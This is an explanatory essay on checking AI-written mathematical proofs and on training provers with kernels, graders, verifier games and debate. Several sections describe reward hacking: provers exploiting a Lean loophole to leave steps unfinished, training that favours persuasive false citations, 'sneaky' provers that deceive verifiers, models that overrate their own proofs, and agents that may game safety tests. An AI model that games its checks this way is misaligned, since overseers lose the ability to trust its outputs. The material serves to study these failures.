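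The choice of standard can greatly change the amount of checking needed. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 proofs are flawless and another 40 have only repairable slips. If every step must be correct, p is 0.02 and experts without a filter need 50 reviews per valid proof. If repairable slips are acceptable, p is 0.06 and the same experts need about 17.

Huang and colleagues found the same problem when they examined 20 cases in which GPT-5 had rejected a solution that graders had marked correct. In nine, GPT-5 had found a critical error that the graders had missed. In another nine, it had found a minor error, so the right verdict depended on how strict the grading was meant to be. The other two rejections were baseless. Many apparent false rejections by strong models may therefore be mistakes in the reference grades.

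Nie and colleagues also corrected the labels of 5 of the 42 Hard2Verify solutions originally marked valid. One was about a rectangle divided into smaller ones, no three of which share a corner. It included the false claim that every cut must run all the way across, leaving parallel strips. If we cut a square in half horizontally and then cut only the bottom half vertically, no three pieces share a corner, but the pieces are not parallel strips. The formula for reviews per valid proof assumes that experts never make such mistakes.

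Nie and colleagues also ran OSVerify, this time with frontier models, on 11 OpenAI preprints that each claimed to solve a central problem in some area. It found nontrivial mistakes in all 11, which human experts confirmed, but the main conclusions still held after revisions. All 11 preprints therefore fail if every step has to be correct, but pass if only the main result has to survive.

This is strong evidence that such a filter can find errors worth correcting, but it doesn't show how much expert time the filter saves, because experts also have to read any false alarms. In another case, OSVerify found a mistake that people and 12 rounds of AI review had missed in a paper on the Manin constant, a quantity in the theory of elliptic curves.

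### Who pays for a cheap grade?

A model can grade a proof with no expert time and much less computing than a large formalization requires. Nie and colleagues estimate that OSVerify reads and writes about 187,000 tokens per contest solution. Grading many attempts takes more computing. Huang and colleagues describe systems that check each candidate proof 64 times, so solving one olympiad problem can take thousands of requests to a model.

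Most of the checking effort comes after grading. A grader can give a proof 5 out of 7 without finding every error, and model graders miss many errors, so the people who use the proof either check it themselves or accept the risk that it is wrong. Nie and colleagues cite the mathematician Henry Cohn's warning that people who produce AI-generated solutions without verifying them can irresponsibly shift substantial work onto the research community.

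Suppose, with invented figures, that a proof with a good grade still has a 10% chance of a serious error, and that anyone who builds on it loses 40 hours if it fails. The expected loss is 4 hours for one user and 40 hours for ten. A nine-hour review that reliably caught the error would be expected to save time only if at least three people used the proof. The risk is greater when a result relies on several graded proofs, because the chance of an error grows with each proof, as it does with each step of a single proof.

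Grading works well for a proof that few people will use. Its drawbacks grow when many people treat a high grade as enough reason to build on the result. Grading also excludes fewer valid results at first, because it doesn't have to reject anything outright, but people may never read a valid proof that gets a low grade.

| Standard | Computing | Expert hours | Valid results lost |
|---|---|---|---|
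| Formal | From about $10 for an easy conjecture to billions of tokens for Fermat's Last Theorem; repeat checks cost much less | Few if Mathlib already has the statement; possibly dozens if it needs thousands of lines of new definitions | Every valid proof that nobody has formalized yet |
| Human-checkable | None without a filter; about 187,000 tokens per contest solution with OSVerify | When 2% of proofs are valid, about 50 reviews per valid proof without a filter, and 22 or 6 with the example filters | Proofs that the filter wrongly removes (5% in the example) and proofs that experts cannot follow |
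| Graded | Low for one verdict; thousands of requests when a system grades many attempts | Few at first if a model does the grading; more later, when users check the proof or run into its errors | Few outright, but valid proofs with low grades may go unread |

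## What models learn from each standard, and where mathematics stops

Developers also use checks like these to train the models that write proofs, so a fault in one checker can affect thousands of later proofs. The usual method is reinforcement learning. A model writes several proofs of the same statement, and each gets a score, called a reward. Training then makes the model more likely to write proofs like those that scored above average. This reinforces whatever raised the score, including habits the developers didn't want.

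### Rewards from kernels, graders and readers

Under the formal standard, a model writes Lean code and earns a reward of 1 if the kernel accepts it and 0 if not, regardless of how confident any accompanying prose sounds. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) note in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* that earlier Lean-based provers depended heavily on the reliability of this check to generate large amounts of training data.

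The reward depends only on what the kernel checks. A clear proof gets the same reward as one full of inexplicable steps, so training doesn't discourage the "odorless" proofs that Klowden and Tao describe. If the model also writes the formal statement, it can get the reward by making the statement easier to prove. Training will also reinforce any trick that gets past the checker, such as leaving steps unfinished, which an old version of Lean accepted in some of DeepSeek-Prover V2's proofs.

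The kernel also gives the same 0 to gibberish and to a proof that lacks one lemma. When every attempt at a problem fails, none scores above average, so the model learns nothing from them. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 16 attempts will all fail about 85% of the time. A grader can still rank the failures, for example by giving 0.5 to one with the right strategy and a small gap.

The human-checkable standard suggests rewarding a model when readers can tell whether its proof is right. People read too slowly to judge millions of training examples, so researchers have used a weaker model in place of the human reader.

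### Training with a grader

DeepSeekMath-V2, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, learned to write informal proofs from a grader's scores. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe the recipe:

1. Experts mark AI-written proofs of contest problems. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound one with minor errors or omissions gets 0.5, and a fatally flawed one gets 0.
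2. A grader model learns to predict these marks. Its reward is 1 minus the distance between its mark and the experts'.
3. Another model, the meta-verifier, checks whether the errors that the grader reports are real. Without this check, the grader could earn the full reward by giving a bad proof the right mark and inventing the reasons.
4. The model that writes proofs gets the grader's mark as a reward.

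Shao and colleagues then noticed that when they asked the model to assess its own proof, it tended to call the proof correct even when the grader easily found flaws. They therefore added a reward for accurate self-assessment. For a response in the required format, the total is

R = 0.76s + 0.24m(1 − |s′ − s|),

where s is the grader's mark, s′ is the mark the model gives itself, and m is the meta-verifier's score for the model's critique. Suppose the grader gives a proof 0. A model that admits the failure and explains it well earns 0.24, while one that claims a perfect proof earns nothing. First Proof's third batch also gave systems a reason to admit failure, but they did so by leaving the page blank.

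This scheme rewards honesty only when the grader is right. If the grader wrongly gives a flawed proof a score of 1, a model that overlooks the flaw can earn the full reward of 1, while a model that points out the flaw and scores its proof 0 earns 0.76.

Human experts also did less as training went on, and in the last two rounds models produced all the new labels. Each proof was analyzed several times independently, and the meta-verifier reviewed the reported errors. If no analysis found a real error, the proof was labeled correct, so a flawed proof became an example of good reasoning if every analysis missed its errors. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with experts' judgments in spot checks.

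The contest results are strong evidence that the recipe can work. Experts assessed the model's best proofs and found that it had fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. The best human score was 90.

### Requiring every check to approve

A more recent system, NVIDIA's Nemotron, scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 olympiad, one point above the gold-medal cutoff. Moshkov and colleagues trained one of its models with largely the same rewards as DeepSeekMath-V2, but dropped the reward for self-assessment. They chose 9,597 problems that their starting model solved in one, two or three out of four attempts, so a batch of attempts is likely to contain both successes and failures.

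The trained models then search for a proof by writing many attempts, grading them and revising the best ones. In tests with one model, each proof got 64 checks. At least 60 had to return a readable score, and all the readable scores had to be a perfect 1. At the olympiad, the system used 16 checks from two models and required all 16 to approve. The system uses these votes to decide when to stop searching, and they are not part of the training reward.

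Requiring unanimity makes sense because most checks will miss a subtle error. If each check has a 30% chance of finding the error, independently of the others, a majority of 16 checks will find it only about 3% of the time, but at least one will find it 99.7% of the time. In practice, Huang and colleagues found that majority voting hardly improved grading, while rejecting a proof after any single objection did improve it.

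The 16-vote rule produces many false rejections. Moshkov and colleagues had three other models judge 300 proofs, many of them chosen as hard cases. The rule accepted about 1% of the proofs that these models considered wrong, but also rejected 81% of those they considered right. Accepting proofs with 14 approvals would have raised false acceptances to 17%. The team preferred the strict rule because a rejected proof can still be revised, while a false acceptance ends the search. That reasoning wouldn't suit a journal, where contributors can't produce hundreds of new versions of a rejected proof in an hour.

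Graders can all agree and still be wrong when they share a weakness. Three Nemotron models gave one proof a perfect score in all 24 of their checks, although an explicit counterexample refutes its answer. At the olympiad, both the system's own graders and an outside jury of models overestimated the system's total by about two points. The whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6, where human graders gave the proofs one point each.

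### How training selects persuasive errors

A grader that makes occasional mistakes on ordinary proofs can do much worse on proofs from a model trained to score well with that grader. The model tries many ways of writing, and training reinforces those that score highly, including ones that hide errors from the grader. This can happen even if the model has no intent to deceive.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model can deal with the hardest step of a proof in two ways. If it tries to prove the step, 10% of its proofs are valid, and the grader accepts 90% of the valid ones and 5% of the invalid ones. If it cites an impressive theorem that doesn't say what it needs, only 5% of its proofs are valid. The grader still accepts 90% of those, but it now accepts 30% of the invalid ones because the gap is harder to see. The acceptance rates are

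0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 13.5% for trying to prove the step, and

0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.30 = 33% for the false citation.

Training therefore favors the false citation. The average reward more than doubles while the share of valid proofs falls by half, so a developer who watches only the reward will think the model has improved. With a working kernel, the average reward would be 10% for the habit of writing real proofs and 5% for the habit of citing falsely, so training would favor real proofs. The grader's reward would encourage false citations like those First Proof's referees found, although nobody has shown that training caused them.

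In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) produced this effect on purpose with school arithmetic problems. They rewarded a large model only for convincing a small grader model that its solutions were correct. They stopped each round of training when fewer than 20% of the large model's answers were right, then retrained the grader on the misleading solutions before starting the next round. The collapse in accuracy generally took longer in later rounds, and eventually some graders lasted the full 8,000 training steps without one. Retraining the grader can therefore help a lot, but the researchers in this experiment knew every correct answer.

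### Prover-verifier games

Kirchner and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether training could make solutions easier for people to check. Their method is a game between a prover, which writes solutions, and a verifier with about a thousandth of the prover's computing in its initial training. It alternates between two stages:

- The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using examples that the prover wrote in earlier rounds.
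- The prover plays one of two roles. In the "helpful" role it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect ones that do.

The sneaky role keeps the verifier from relying on style. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) gives an example in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. After one round, the sneaky prover calculated 5 × 9 = 36, an obvious arithmetic error. By the third round, it gave Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. The arithmetic is now correct, but the setup is wrong because it makes Shawna five times as old as Aliya instead of three.

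To test whether people benefited, Kirchner and colleagues asked 75 contractors to judge solutions in 45 seconds each, and later excluded four who did no better than chance. The solutions from a prover trained only to get the right answer grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, and people made nearly twice as many mistakes on them as on the original model's solutions. The helpful prover's solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's, but it gained only half as much accuracy as the prover trained only on answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the "legibility tax". Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the helpful prover's accuracy at 60%, compared with 80% for the prover trained only on answers.

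The verifier's size mattered. With a verifier ten times smaller, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated into repetition. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool, and the solutions were again hard to read. A stand-in for a human reader may therefore need to be moderately weaker than the prover.

The experiment shows that rewarding correctness alone can make reasoning harder to check. It is weak evidence about research proofs, which experts study for hours and which have no answer key. The finding that people also had more trouble with the later sneaky solutions comes from a pilot study of 10 people who saw the rounds in order, so practice or tiredness could have affected the results.

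Kim and Lee tried to make solutions checkable without losing accuracy by dividing the work between two models. One learns to solve problems, and a separate "translator" learns to rewrite its solutions so that a small verifier can check them. On school arithmetic, the solver got 57.0% right and the translated solutions got 56.9%. A single model that they trained with roughly Kirchner's method got 22.3%. The translations were generally shorter and better organized than the original solutions, but nobody tested whether people found them easier to check.

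It is unclear how well this would work for proofs. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it gives the same final answer as the original. A proof's conclusion is the theorem, so any attempt to prove the same theorem would pass that test. The translator could quietly repair or replace the argument, as a model can when it turns a written proof into Lean. That is harmless if readers check the new proof, but the original would still be unchecked.

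### Debating one step at a time

*AI Safety via Debate* (Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, 2018) proposes having two AI systems argue for opposite answers and rewarding the one that a person judges the winner. Each system then has a reason to find the weakest point in the other's argument, so the person may not have to read all of it.

For a long proof, the defender could state a claim that the argument establishes by its midpoint. The opponent says which half contains an error, the defender splits that half, and they repeat this until a single step remains. The judge checks only that step. A proof with 1,000 steps takes 10 rounds, and the 17 million lines of the first Riemann hypothesis proof would take about 25 if each line counted as a step. Irving and colleagues showed that with perfect debaters, a judge with limited computing power could in theory settle questions far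 too hard for that judge alone.

Kirchner and colleagues summarize early tests of debate, which had mixed results. In one, debates between people did not help judges who had little time. In others, debate helped people more than hearing from a single adviser who might be lying, and training models to be persuasive helped judges reach the right answer. These studies mainly used questions about a short story, where a debater can quote the text to prove a point. Someone judging a mathematical argument needs to follow the disputed step, which is often harder than checking a quotation.

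In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described a more basic difficulty called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can present a long argument that contains an error without either debater knowing where it is. The honest debater may be sure the conclusion is false but still unable to tell which half of the argument contains the error.

Suppose a debater claims that a 600-digit number N is prime because no whole number from 2 up to its square root divides it. The opponent runs Rabin's test and finds a witness, which proves that N isn't prime. But to win by splitting the argument, the opponent has to say which half of the range contains a divisor, then which quarter, and so on about 1,000 times. This means factoring N, which can be far too hard. Here the opponent could show the judge the witness instead, but many arguments offer no such shortcut.

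Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras addressed this problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). A prover splits its claim into smaller ones, and an estimator gives each a probability of being true. The prover then picks one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. The estimator no longer has to find the error. If the prover divides the possible divisors into 100 ranges that look equally suspicious, the estimator can give each claim of "no divisor here" a probability of 99%. Together, these estimates allow for one false claim among the hundred, which is enough to reject the conclusion.

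Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater can win with about as much computing as its opponent, but only if the argument is stable, meaning that slightly different probabilities would not change the conclusion. A long proof that needs every step seems a poor fit, because slight drops in confidence at each step can together overturn the conclusion. Debate looks better suited to arguments with several independent lines of evidence. A kernel is a better way to check a long proof whenever someone can formalize it.

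### Proving that an AI system is safe

Many of the arguments that people most need to check are not mathematical. A developer may argue that a model is safe to release because it passed certain tests and because a monitor would catch it if it misbehaved. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that such arguments should come as close as possible to proofs. Their approach has three parts:

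- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world
- a safety specification, which says which outcomes are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a checkable certificate that the system meets the specification in that model, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't

The case for this resembles the case for the formal standard. Tests cover only the situations that somebody tried, but a proof covers every situation in the model. An untrusted AI system can write the proof, since a checker will catch its errors. People then have to review only the world model and the specification.

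Critics reply that those are the hard parts. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, and that we usually can't describe the physical world precisely enough for a proof to guarantee what happens in it. Suppose an AI system controls a tank that must stay below 90°C. In the model, the tank heats by at most 3°C per second and its valve closes within 2 seconds. If the system always starts closing the valve at 80°C, we can prove that the temperature never exceeds 80 + 3 × 2 = 86°C. But if the real valve is rusty and takes 5 seconds to close, the tank can reach 95°C, even though the proof is still valid and would pass a kernel's check.

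This is the statement fidelity problem in a harder form. Experts can compare a formal definition of a prime number with the standard one, but no standard definition of "harm" covers everything an AI system might do. Dalrymple and colleagues allow world models to include uncertainty, which would help with the valve if someone had thought to include rust. The objection is strongest for general-purpose assistants and much weaker for narrow systems. Engineers can measure a valve, and knowing that software has no bugs of a certain kind is useful even without a guarantee about the whole world.

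Some habits from proof checking could help with arguments that nobody can formalize. The format that Barkallah and colleagues designed needs no formal language, and its map of which claims depend on which must not contain circular dependencies. This rule would expose circular reasoning in a safety case, such as trusting a monitor because the model behaves well and trusting the model because the monitor has reported nothing. But they tested the format only on mathematics, and splitting up an argument doesn't show whether a laboratory test predicts what a model will do after release.

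### Judging research plans

A plan for safety research is even further from a formal proof, because experts often disagree about which plans are good. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models could predict experts' preferences. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 research proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

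At first, researchers who scored the same proposals agreed on which was better only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. After the discussions, they agreed 68% of the time on judgments that a researcher felt strongly confident about. Baig and colleagues built the final test from 92 pairs of proposals with confident judgments and scores that differed by at least 2 points. They estimate that an expert would choose the preferred proposal 77% of the time.

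The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the preferred choice 60% of the time. None of the others did clearly better than chance. With more reasoning effort, Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60%, and from 46% to 58% when models instead scored one proposal at a time. No other model improved with more effort in both versions. Models' great progress in mathematics has evidently not brought similar progress in this kind of judgment.

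The models' mistakes suggest what a developer would reinforce by using the models as graders. Swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's estimated preference by as much as 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much credit to proposals that answered the original question closely, despite instructions not to focus on that. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy on pairs written for the same question rose by 17 points, though there were only 18 such pairs. Showing the models examples of the researchers' preferences did not reliably help, and the models often used them to work out which techniques a particular researcher liked. A model trained on such verdicts would probably learn to repeat the question's wording and cater to the judge's tastes.

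The expert figure also deserves caution. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the test measures agreement with experts, not whether the experts were right. The schedule gave each researcher about six minutes per proposal before the discussion, and a commenter on the forum post for *TASTE* doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. A mathematical referee spends eight to ten hours on a typical paper. The 77% also applies to pairs selected because one researcher had a clear preference, so agreement on ordinary pairs is probably lower.

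AI systems have done much better at safety research when a program can measure the result. In another study from August 2026, Anthropic had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten known failures in models, such as deception. The agents could try a method, see the score and try again, and their best methods beat ideas from experienced researchers. But Anthropic warns that its tests are only proxies for real-world misbehavior, and it didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. An agent that improves such a score might have made the model safer or found a weakness in the test.
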